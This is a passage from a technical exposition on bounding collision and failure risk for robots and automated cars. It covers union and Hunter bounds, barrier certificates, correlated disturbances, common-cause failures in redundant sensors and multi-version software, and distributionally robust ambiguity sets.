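If the steps are completely dependent and equally risky, either every step fails or none does, so the mission risk equals the per-step risk. For 1,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, the union bound gives 0.1, independence gives 0.095 and complete dependence gives 0.0001.

The true value can lie anywhere between the Fréchet bounds, the tightest limits that follow from the per-step risks alone:

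largest p_t ≤ mission risk ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_N)

The mission risk equals the upper limit when no mission can fail at more than one step, and the lower limit when every failed mission includes a failure at the riskiest step.

Dependence is positive here when all the steps are safe together more often than they would be if they were independent. The mission risk is then below the product formula's value, so assuming independence is conservative. This is common in robots, because a robot that has drifted close to a wall is still close to it a moment later. When dependence is negative, the mission risk is above the formula's value. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, warn that assuming independence can underestimate the risk. This happens, for example, when a car could hit a post on its left or one on its right, but not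 both.

However, the true risk is never more than about 1.58 times the figure calculated by assuming independence, and in the example with 1,000 steps it is at most 5 percent higher. The union bound accounts for this possible underestimate without any assumption about dependence, so there is little reason to assume independence here.

The product formula can also hold when failures are linked through the robot's position. Mestres and colleagues require that, from every safe state, the system stays safe in the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of H safe steps is the probability that step 1 is safe, times the probability that step 2 is safe given that step 1 was, and so on. Each factor is at least 1 − δ, so the product is at least (1 − δ)^H. This formula gives their 88 percent limit for the robot in the corridor, since 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88. It holds only if the disturbance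 in each step is independent of earlier ones.

### Dividing a risk budget

Motion planners also use the union bound in reverse, dividing the permitted mission risk Δ into shares that sum to at most Δ and keeping the risk of each step below its share. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, call this risk allocation and illustrate it with a racing car that must finish quickly with less than a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall. A good driver leaves a wide margin on the straight and a narrow one at the corner, since driving close to the wall saves time only at the corner.

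Suppose this race has 1,000 steps with Gaussian position errors. If each step gets an equal share of the risk budget, one in a million, every step needs a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. Giving 90 percent of the budget to ten steps at the corner reduces the margin there to 3.75. The margin elsewhere rises only to 5.20, because Gaussian tails fall so quickly.

A plan that uses its whole budget according to the union bound may still be much safer than the budget allows. Ono and colleagues calculate that none of the budget is unused if no two failures can occur on the same run, and that (N − 1)/N of it is unused if all N failures always coincide. If the failures are independent, the unused part is tiny, so with a budget of 1 percent the true risk is at least 0.995 percent. Ono and colleagues expected little of the budget to go unused in most practical problems, arguing that a collision at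 one time step does not usually imply collisions at others. Later measurements contradict this when the steps are short.

### Double counting with shorter time steps

A robot that enters an obstacle may stay inside it for several time steps. The union bound counts the same collision once for each step, so the count increases as the steps get shorter. If the steps are very long, the bound can miss a collision, because the robot can cut through the corner of an obstacle between two checks.

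Frey, Steiner and How measured the first effect in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020), using a simulated car in randomly generated environments. In 100 plans checked for collisions only along the intended path, the average risk was 26 percent, and the union bound had a median relative error of 948 percent. In 50 plans optimised for a risk of at most 10 percent, the average risk was 3.2 percent and the median error was 1,162 percent. A planner that relies on bounds this loose may reject every route, even when a safe one exists.

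In *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2022) varied the number of checks along 100 planned routes. They compared the union bound with the risk estimated from 100,000 simulated runs per route, which averaged 0.27.

| Sampling rate | Average error of the union bound | Routes on which it was conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.14 | 28% |
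| 10 | −0.002 | 59% |
| 20 | +0.31 | 82% |
| 55 | +1.50 | 100% |
| 100 | +2.98 | 100% |

At the highest sampling rate, the average "probability" was above 3. At a rate of 10, the average estimate was almost perfect only because overestimates on some routes cancelled underestimates on others. The union bound is still a valid limit on the risk at the sampled moments, but it does not cover collisions between them, so an analyst cannot safely choose the sampling rate that gives the most plausible answer.

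Assuming independence doesn't solve the problem. If an analyst divides the mission into 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 and keeps the risk of being in collision at each one at 1 in 10,000, the independent figure rises from 0.095 to 0.63. It tends to 1 as the division becomes finer, as Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, point out. They describe three situations that call for different calculations:

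- In a mine with falling debris, the obstacles change much faster than the robot moves, so independence between positions is a reasonable model.
- For a boat crossing a minefield, new risk comes only from the water that the boat covers for the first time in each step.
- For a warehouse robot near a pillar whose fixed position is uncertain, one unknown quantity applies to the whole mission. The risk is the probability that the pillar stands somewhere in the area the robot sweeps, however many steps the analyst uses.

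The choice should therefore depend on what makes a collision uncertain. If the uncertainty comes from falling debris, the per-step risk should also shrink as steps get shorter, because debris has less time to fall during each one.

### Tighter bounds

A tighter bound counts only new failures. If a mission fails, then either it fails at step 1 or there is a later step t at which it is unsafe after being safe at step t − 1. Adding the probabilities of these events gives

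mission risk ≤ (p_1 + … + p_N) − (p_1,2 + p_2,3 + … + p_(N−1),N)

where p_(t−1),t is the probability of being unsafe at both steps. This is a simple form of Hunter's bound. The general form subtracts the overlaps for any set of pairs that connects all the steps without forming a loop, and it uses the set with the largest total.

Suppose a mission has 1,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe step is followed by another with probability 0.9. Two consecutive steps are then both unsafe with probability 0.00009, and Hunter's bound on the mission's risk is 0.0101, about a tenth of the union bound. If each step depends only on the one before it, the exact risk is 0.0100, only slightly below Hunter's bound.

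In their 2021 paper, Patil and Tanaka tested these bounds on 100 random routes for a robot with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. The union bound, capped at 1, had a mean absolute error of 40.6 percentage points. Hunter's full bound reduced the error to 8.6 points, and the simple form reduced it to 10.3. On average, the simple form took 0.18 seconds to compute, compared with 2.4 seconds for the full bound and 47 seconds for simulation. Like the union bound, the simple form is a sum over time, so a planner can use it while searching for a route.

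The improvement requires the joint probabilities of failure for pairs of steps. Hunter's formula subtracts these probabilities, so an analyst who overestimates the chance that consecutive steps both fail will understate the mission risk, which can make the bound false. A conservative analysis therefore subtracts a lower limit on each joint probability.

The 2022 paper uses exactly such a limit in a bound that also covers collisions between the checks. It models the robot's deviation from its route as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. For a walk w that starts at zero and a wall at distance d, the reflection principle states that

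P( w reaches d before time t ) = 2 · P( w(t) ≥ d )

Once the walk has reached the wall, it is equally likely to finish on either side, so the probability of touching the wall is twice the probability of finishing beyond it. An earlier method by Ariu and colleagues applied this formula to each interval of the route, but it started every calculation from time zero and so counted earlier risk again. Its average error was 0.97. Calculating the risk within each interval reduced the error to 0.66, and subtracting a lower limit on the overlap between neighbouring intervals reduced it to 0.28. All three methods were conservative on every route, although an average excess of 0.28 is about as large as the average risk.

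Frey and colleagues estimate the probability of crossing from a safe to an unsafe position in each interval. The median relative error of their estimate fell to 32 percent for the plans with unrestricted risk and 41 percent for the others. But the estimate was conservative in only 92 and 86 percent of cases, even with a 5 percent tolerance, so it may help a planner compare routes but cannot serve as a guaranteed limit.

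### When failure takes many errors together

The direction of caution reverses when errors are harmful only in combination. Suppose the braking car's detector misses 10 percent of frames, and the car crashes only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. The Fréchet bounds for this case concern the probability that all the errors occur:

max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n errors occur) ≤ smallest p_t

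Positive dependence now raises the risk. The same holds for redundant sensors, which cause an accident only if they fail together.

If misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. Suppose instead that a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9. Statisticians call such a chain with a fixed overall error rate the Klotz model, and also use it for dependent tests. The first miss has probability 0.1 and each of the next nine has probability 0.9, so the result is

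0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.039

Under complete dependence, the risk is 0.1. All three calculations use the same miss rate, but assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of almost 400 million if the chain is correct and a billion if dependence is complete. When a single failure was enough, independence could understate the risk by a factor of at most 1.58.

A longer drive involves both kinds of combination, because a crash needs ten consecutive misses but any such run is enough. Over 1,000 frames, the chain produces almost four of these runs on average. If misses were independent, about one drive in 11 million of that length would contain one.

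Fitting a chain to data is better than assuming independence, but it can still be very optimistic. Suppose that on 5 percent of drives the fog is so dense that the detector misses every frame, and on the others it misses 5.3 percent of frames independently. The overall miss rate is again 10 percent. In the pooled data, a miss follows a miss 53 percent of the time, so the fitted chain gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.53^9, or about 0.0003, for ten misses in a row. The true probability is 0.05, roughly 160 times higher. The chain's estimate is too low because it conditions only on the previous frame, whereas the fog lasts for the whole drive.

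An analyst who knows only that the miss rate is 0.1 has to use 0.1 as the upper bound on the probability of ten misses in a row. To justify a smaller bound, the analyst needs an upper limit c on the chance of another miss after any run of earlier misses and in any weather. The probability of ten misses is then at most 0.1 × c^9, which is one in a million when c is about 0.28. In dense fog another miss is certain, so c is 1 and the bound returns to 0.1, unless the analyst excludes foggy drives and adds their probability to the failure bound.

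### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids adding up separate step risks by tracking one function B of the state. The function is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. While the system is safe, the expected value of B may rise by at most a constant c in one step:

E[ B(x(t + 1)) | everything up to time t ] ≤ B(x(t)) + c

The bound follows in three steps.

1. Imagine freezing the system as soon as it enters an unsafe state, so that B keeps the value it has there. The condition still holds, because a frozen B does not rise at all.
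2. Apply the condition T times and average over all possible runs. The expected value of B at time T is at most B(x(0)) + cT.
3. At time T, B is at least 1 on every run that has failed and at least 0 on every other run. Its expected value is therefore at least the failure probability.

Together these give

failure probability ≤ B(x(0)) + cT

Each failed run counts once, however long it would have stayed in the unsafe set. When c is zero, B is a nonnegative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is at most its current value. The result is then a special case of Ville's inequality and holds for any horizon. Engineers can also learn certificates from samples when they don't know the disturbance's distribution.

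Consider a drone that flies along a corridor while gusts push it sideways. Its distance from the centre line is x, and each gust adds a displacement w with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + w(t)

If the walls are at distance L on either side, B(x) = x²/L² is a suitable function. It equals 1 at the walls, and for independent gusts

E[(x + w)²] = x² + 2x · E[w] + E[w²] = x² + σ²

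so c = σ²/L². With σ = 1 centimetre, L = 0.5 metres and 100 steps, a drone that starts in the centre hits a wall with probability at most 0.04. For Gaussian gusts, the true risk is only about one in a million. The certificate is loose because it uses only the variance of the gusts. Mestres and colleagues likewise criticise earlier supermartingale conditions for using only an average, which can be conservative when an engineer knows more about the disturbance.

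### Wind that persists

Real wind persists from one control step to the next. In the extreme case, one gust lasts for the whole flight. The displacement after 100 steps is then 100w, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the gust is Gaussian, it pushes the drone into a wall with probability 0.62, compared with the supposed limit of 0.04, even though the displacement in each step has the same marginal distribution as before.

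The derivation fails at the term 2x · E[w]. A drone that has drifted to the right has probably been pushed by a rightward wind that will probably continue. The expected gust given the past is therefore not zero, and the term adds to the growth of B. An engineer who checks the condition using the marginal distribution of the wind will miss this. The argument for the product (1 − δ)^H and the reflection principle fail for the same reason, since both assume that new disturbances are independent of old ones.

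Persistent wind raises the risk even though a single collision ends the flight. The rule about positive dependence assumes fixed per-step risks, and persistence changes those risks. The drone reaches the wall only if many small pushes from gusts add up, so the collision itself is a failure that needs many errors together.

The solution is to include the wind in the state. Suppose that each gust keeps a fraction ρ of the previous one and adds an independent change e:

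w(t + 1) = ρ · w(t) + e(t)

The pair (x, w) now contains everything from the past that affects the future, and the only new disturbance is e. Let k = 1/(1 − ρ), so that kw is the total further drift to expect from the present gust. One function that satisfies the conditions is

B(x, w) = 2 · [ (x + kw)² + (kw)² ] / L²

It is at least 1 whenever the drone is at or beyond a wall, whatever the wind. If the variance of e is (1 − ρ²)σ², which keeps the long-run standard deviation of the wind at σ, the expected value of B grows by at most

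c = 4 · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · σ²/L²

per step. For ρ = 0.9, this is 76 times the growth calculated for independent gusts. Starting in still air, the drone would need walls 4.4 metres away for the same 4 percent guarantee, instead of 0.5 metres. Part of the increase comes from the simplicity of this function, and a more elaborate one could reduce it. The result also depends heavily on ρ: raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the growth by more than ten, so the engineer needs a cautious upper estimate of how long gusts last.

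Other parts of a system can carry memory too. Frey and colleagues note that a robot with incomplete sensor information may satisfy the conditions for this kind of analysis only if the analysis includes the internal state of its estimator and controller. For instance, if a filter averages recent position readings, an old error can keep affecting how the robot steers.

### Allowing for correlated missed detections

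Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, apply a supermartingale argument to missed detections. Their system, CORE, uses a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, to work out which areas a robot should avoid, such as the floor around a warning sign. A hazard that is hard to detect in one image will probably be hard to detect in the next, so they reserve a share γ of the permitted risk δ for situations in which detection does not work at all. For all other situations, they assume a lower detection rate than they measured.

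The certificate concerns the distance r to the nearest unsafe area that the robot has not detected. Up to a constant factor, its function is

B = ℓ/(r + ℓ)

where ℓ is a positive constant. B reaches 1 when the robot enters the area. If its expected value starts no higher than δ − γ and does not rise, Ville's inequality limits the risk to δ − γ. Adding γ by the union bound gives a total of δ.

The published guarantee that 90 percent of journeys are safe rests on a less cautious calculation than the general method. Ravichandran and colleagues assign a third of the total risk to γ in the main text, but in the appendix they calculate the certificate with γ = 0, a choice they describe as "not conservative". They then multiply the miss probabilities for three successive looks, so an assumed detection rate of 75 percent gives a 0.25³, or 1.6 percent, chance of missing a hazard all three times. If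 the situation alone determined whether the model could see the hazard, all three looks would fail together and that chance would be 25 percent. They acknowledge that their guarantee would then fall to 75 percent.

Reducing the detection rate from 85 to 75 percent does little to close this gap. The model correctly identified unsafe regions in 85 of 100 test images, and 75 percent is a statistical lower limit based on that result. For 85 successes in 100 independent trials, the lower limit at 99 percent confidence is about 75 percent. The reduction may therefore cover the sampling error and leave almost no margin for dependence between looks.

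In simulation, CORE prevented unsafe behaviour in 28 of 30 runs (93 percent), which Ravichandran and colleagues present as support for the guarantee. But the runs were five repetitions of each of six tasks, so they provide less evidence than 30 different situations would. On a real four-legged robot, the figure was 13 of 15. One simulated failure suggests that dependence is not complete, because the model missed a visible wet-floor sign in one run but handled the same task correctly in the other four. The real risk probably lies between the two calculations, but a 90 percent guarantee needs evidence about repeated misses of the same hazard, which a detection rate averaged over separate images does not provide.

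## Dependence between redundant sensors and software

Ravichandran and colleagues multiplied the miss probabilities of three looks by a single model. Multiplication seems easier to defend when the looks come from separate devices. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors and brakes if either one reports an obstacle. If each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million. The pair then appears to match a single detector that misses a thousand times less often, and engineers can test each detector on thousands of obstacles instead of millions. False alarms become more frequent, since either detector can trigger the brakes.

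By the Fréchet bounds, the individual failure rates allow any joint failure probability from zero to 1 in 1,000. The true value depends largely on common-cause failures, in which one event or condition, such as a power cut or dense fog, disables several channels together. Two programming teams making the same mistake can also cause such a failure.

### Difficulty that varies between inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even programs written in complete isolation tend to fail on the same inputs. They consider the population of all programs that developers might write to one specification, and define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the fraction of those programs that fail on it. Developing two versions separately then amounts to drawing two programs at random from this population, and the joint failure probability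 follows in three steps.

1. On a fixed input x, the two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
2. In operation the input varies, so the overall probability is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs that occur in use.
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (E[θ])². Because a variance is never negative, the product never overstates the joint risk in this model. The product is exact only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from a set with probability zero.

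Suppose that 1 percent of conditions are difficult, that each channel fails 10 percent of the time in them, and that neither fails otherwise. Each channel has a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent. When one channel fails, the conditions must be difficult, so the other channel's failure probability is 0.1 instead of 0.001. A third such channel would lower the joint risk to 1 in 100,000, whereas multiplying the three failure rates gives 1 in a billion.

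*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a random pair fail with probability 0.0037. If the failures were independent, the probability for the pair would be 0.000034. Adding the second program removes only about a third of the risk, because most of the programs that developers would write fail on the same two inputs.

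Hardware follows the same pattern. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a model that Hughes published in 1987, in which operating environments take the place of inputs and some environments stress components more than others do. If two identical pumps each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail lies between p² and p. It is p² if the stress never varies, and p if every environment makes either both pumps fail or neither. Two sensors of the same type resemble the pumps, since heat or dirt can affect both.

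### Deliberately different designs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the same argument gives

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

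The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Different designs can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that a camera and a radar each fail only in difficult conditions, which make up 1 percent of all conditions for each sensor, and that each fails 10 percent of the time in them. If their difficult conditions never coincide, they never fail together. If the difficult conditions overlap in 0.1 percent of all conditions, both sensors fail with probability 0.001 × 0.1², or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the product of their failure rates. The product is a valid bound only if the overlap is at most 0.01 percent of all conditions.

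Mixing designs can help even when the covariance is positive. For any two numbers, θ_A · θ_B is at most (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2, so if a random pair of A versions is as risky as a random pair of B versions, a mixed pair is no riskier than either. Littlewood illustrates this with invented data on two types of component. The estimated failure probabilities are 0.091 and 0.076 for the two single-type pairs and 0.066 for a mixed pair, which would be 0.029 if its components failed independently.

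The advantage of using different development methods depends on the methods being about equally good. If method B produces much less reliable versions than method A, a pair with one version from each can be worse than two versions from A. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that diverse methods can increase the risk in a three-channel system with a majority vote. They saw no way to justify a negative covariance in a real application, so multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is not a conservative assumption, even when the channels have different designs.

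### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding whether simulated radar echoes justified launching an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program, an earlier version of which had gone through several million tests.

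The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If their failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such inputs.

The published counts are enough to calculate the benefit of a second version. An average program failed 702 times, and an average pair failed together 13 times, compared with the 0.36 expected if their failures were independent. Adding a second version therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54, but multiplying the two failure rates would have understated the pair's risk by a factor of 36.

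Pairs of versions varied widely in how often they failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them, so using both would have been no safer than using version 8 alone. Many other pairs never failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were oversights in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested only for 0.

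Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, criticized the experiment along with three of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed that experiments at UCLA, where Avizienis worked, had produced different results.

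In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200-input acceptance test, and that these programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six in their own experiment, and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part. That study, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had also rejected independence.

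The reply effectively answers the claim of conflicting results. Neither side had data from professional teams working on large systems, so the degree of dependence in such systems remained an open question. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim that redundancy is worthless. In their data, three-version systems with majority voting failed on average 0.004% of the time.

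Some manufacturers use diversity without relying on it in their calculations. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus put diverse software into the A320 family, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against software diversity for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

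### The beta factor

An analyst who claims only the reliability of the better channel is safe under any dependence, but gets no numerical benefit from the other. Engineers who want partial credit often use a beta factor, β, which is the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

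Here βp covers failures from common causes, and (1 − β)²p² covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the result is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from common causes.

β is the share of channel failures in which a common cause also disables the other channels, and engineers ideally estimate it from records of similar equipment. Littlewood cites a 1981 report by Bourne and colleagues, which claimed that some data existed for values between 0.07 and 0.4. When each channel's failure probability p is 0.001, this range makes joint failure about 70 to 400 times as likely as it would be if the channels failed independently.

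Bourne and colleagues consider a system that needs two of its three channels and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the channels were independent, each could have a failure probability of up to 0.018. A realistic allowance for common causes reduces this limit to 0.005. The formula βp + 3(1 − β)²p² gives the same limit when β is about 0.19. With β = 0.07 the limit is 0.010, and with β = 0.4 it is 0.0025, so the choice of β changes the requirement by a factor of four.

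The evidence for any particular value of β is weak. Littlewood describes direct evidence of common failures as extremely sparse and the methods for estimating dependence from a system's design as very poor. The data that Bourne and colleagues used also came from hardware. An average can also mislead, because some pairs of programs may be far more dependent than others. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average chance that a second version failed when the first did was 13/702, or about 0.02, but version 20 always failed when version 8 did. An analyst who borrows β from other equipment should therefore take a value from the top of the plausible range.

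A β that is correct now may become too small as the channels improve. Suppose p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, so common causes contribute 0.0001. If better testing removes 90 percent of the separate failures but none of the common ones, p falls to 0.00019 and β rises to 0.53. An analyst who kept β at 0.1 would understate the joint risk by a factor of about five. Littlewood considered such a rise possible but found little hard evidence for or against it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

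Littlewood proposes another method for engineers who have failure records from each operating environment. They estimate each channel's failure probability in every environment, multiply the channels' probabilities within each environment, and average the products, weighted by how often each environment occurs. This method assumes that the channels fail independently within each environment rather than overall, so the environments must account for whatever makes the channels fail together.

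### Two sensing systems in one car

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) use redundancy to reduce the driving data needed to validate automated cars. Much of the paper develops driving rules that prevent collisions if every car obeys them. A car can follow these rules only if it knows where the other vehicles are, so the safety of its sensing has to be shown separately. It would take more than a billion hours of driving to show by driving alone that dangerous sensing errors are rare enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that smaller data sets are enough if engineers can validate the sensing subsystems separately.

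Full independence is not necessary for this. The condition is one-sided c-approximate independence:

P(both fail) ≤ c · P(A fails) · P(B fails)

If c = 1, the subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would, and larger values allow for positive dependence. Suppose the target is at most one joint failure in a billion hours, with each hour treated as one trial. After N hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. Meeting the target then requires the following amounts of driving.

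| Dependence | Permitted failure rate of each subsystem | Failure-free hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 in 32,000 hours | 95,000 |
| c = 100 | 1 in 320,000 hours | 950,000 |
| c = 1,000 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| Complete dependence | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion |

Even with considerable dependence between the subsystems, at c = 1,000, the argument reduces the required driving by a factor of a thousand. But this holds only if c stays fixed as the subsystems become more reliable. In the beta-factor model, c grows as p falls, because the joint risk is proportional to p rather than p². With β = 0.07, the lowest value for which Bourne and colleagues claimed data, each subsystem would need about 210 million failure-free hours. Their data came from other kinds of equipment, so β could be much lower for a camera and a radar, but using a lower value would require evidence.

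Fog can produce a large c. Suppose that dense fog occurs in 1 hour in 1,000, and that each subsystem independently has a 0.01 probability of failing in a foggy hour. Fog then causes each subsystem to fail once in 100,000 hours on average, which is well within the limit for c = 1. But both fail in the same hour once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate. More generally, if two subsystems fail only in conditions that make up a fraction q of driving, and fail independently within those conditions, then c = 1/q, so rarer conditions produce larger values of c.

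Low sun is less of a problem for this architecture, because it can blind a camera without affecting a radar. Fog scatters the light that both cameras and lidar (laser-based distance sensors) rely on, so a radar offers better protection than a second optical system. However, shared training data can still cause both networks to fail together. If the recordings used to train them contain no overturned lorries, both may fail at the first one they encounter, whatever sensors they use. Littlewood and colleagues argue that in conventional systems, too, sensors that work on different principles reduce shared physical failures but do not guarantee that the software behind them fails independently.

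Testing the subsystems separately cannot establish c, because c depends on how they behave together. Measuring joint failures directly would require the billion hours of testing that the argument was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

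*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends redundant sensing by contrasting it with the usual practice of combining camera, radar and lidar data in a single channel. The sensors in such a channel have overlapping fields of view but are not independent, because the channel needs all three to build an accurate picture. Two complete subsystems would both have to fail at exactly the same time for the system to fail. The paper adds that a sensing error should not count as a failure if it has no effect on driving safety. Separating the subsystems stops a fault in one from disabling the other, and the narrower definition of failure lowers the failure probability p, but neither removes causes that affect both subsystems, such as fog or missing training data.

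A more cautious validation would apply Littlewood's method to each suspected common cause. If fog occurs in 1 hour in 1,000, the joint failure rate in fog must be at most one in a million hours. If nothing else links the subsystems in fog, each must then fail at most once in 1,000 foggy hours. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 foggy hours without a failure. Ordinary driving would take 3 million hours to include that much fog, but a test team can seek it out. This calculation assigns the whole risk budget to fog, so each further common cause would tighten the requirement.

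### Measuring dependence between trained networks

Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function was nearly impossible to estimate for conventional software, because an engineer would have needed many separately written programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many programs written to the same specification. However, inputs can still differ in difficulty, and programs from one language model may contain the same mistakes.

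Perception engineers can also train a network repeatedly. If k of n networks fail on a test image, the fraction of pairs that both fail on it is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The average of this fraction over all test images estimates E[θ²], the joint failure probability of a random pair. The same calculation gives 13 joint failures per million inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Images on which many networks fail also help engineers identify common causes.

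The estimate applies only to networks produced in the same way and to conditions that the test images represent. If the networks differ only in their random starting values, the result does not describe a pair with different sensors and training data. It also does not bound the risk of one particular pair, since some pairs may resemble versions 8 and 20. Engineers need to count joint failures directly for the pair that will go into the car, with extra tests in the conditions where most of the networks performed poorly.

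## Replacing one distribution by a set estimated from samples

Counts of joint failures come from a finite number of tests, as do the variances and error curves in earlier calculations. Another round of tests would give slightly different numbers, and for rare failures a slight difference in the distribution can change the risk by orders of magnitude. A distributionally robust analysis therefore replaces the single estimated distribution with an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution the analyst still considers possible. The bound is the highest failure probability in the set:

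worst-case risk = max Q(failure) over all distributions Q in the ambiguity set

A bound on failure risk computed over a set of distributions holds if the true distribution is in the set, so the analyst has to justify the kind of set and its size.

### Four kinds of ambiguity set

A moment set contains every distribution whose mean and variance equal given values or lie within given limits, whatever the shape of its tail. Cantelli's inequality gives the worst-case risk over the set.

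The other common sets contain all distributions Q within a radius r of a nominal distribution P, which is the analyst's best estimate. They differ in how they measure distance.

Total variation is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. If the nominal failure probability is p, the worst case among distributions within r of P is p + r, capped at 1. This is because a share r of the probability can move anywhere, even to outcomes with probability zero under P. Suppose P describes driving in clear weather and fog occurs on at most a fraction r of drives. The true distribution is then within r of P, and the worst case is ε plus the probability that the assumptions fail.

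Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x)/P(x) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If an outcome has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P, the divergence is infinite and Q is outside the set at every radius. A KL set can therefore include distributions that make known kinds of failure more frequent, but none that introduce new kinds.

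The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. For the braking car's distance error, it is measured in metres. The set includes distributions that give positive probability to errors that are impossible under P, but the limit on Wasserstein distance restricts how much probability can move far.

The table applies each set to a Gaussian distance error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The margin is 0.95 metres, which gives a nominal risk of one in a million. The radii have different units, so the table does not rank the sets by caution.

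| Ambiguity set | What it admits | What it excludes | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 m | Any shape of tail | Any change in mean or variance | 42 in 1,000 |
| Total variation, r = 0.01 | 1 percent of the probability moving anywhere | A larger change in any event's probability | 10 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence, r = 0.01 nats | Known outcomes becoming more or less frequent | Outcomes that P rules out | 1.6 in 1,000 |
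| Wasserstein, r = 1 mm | Small moves of much probability, or large moves of little | Large moves of much probability | 3 in 1,000 |

A Wasserstein radius of 1 millimetre limits only the average distance that errors move, so a few errors can move much further. The worst distribution moves errors of 0.55 to 0.95 metres, about 3 in 1,000 of the total, to just past the margin, and the average movement over all errors is still only 1 millimetre. If no single error could move by more than 1 millimetre, adding 1 millimetre to the margin would be enough.

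### A small shift from one in a million

The KL case takes three steps. To raise the failure probability from p to q with the least divergence, multiply the probability of every failing outcome by q/p and that of every safe outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The divergence is then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The last step is to set this expression equal to r and solve for the value of q above p. With p = 0.000001 and r = 0.01, the solution is q = 0.00157, which makes the first term 0.01157 and the second −0.00157. A shift of 0.01 nats therefore permits a failure probability of about 1.6 in 1,000, nearly 1,600 times the nominal risk, while every safe outcome becomes only 0.16 percent less likely.

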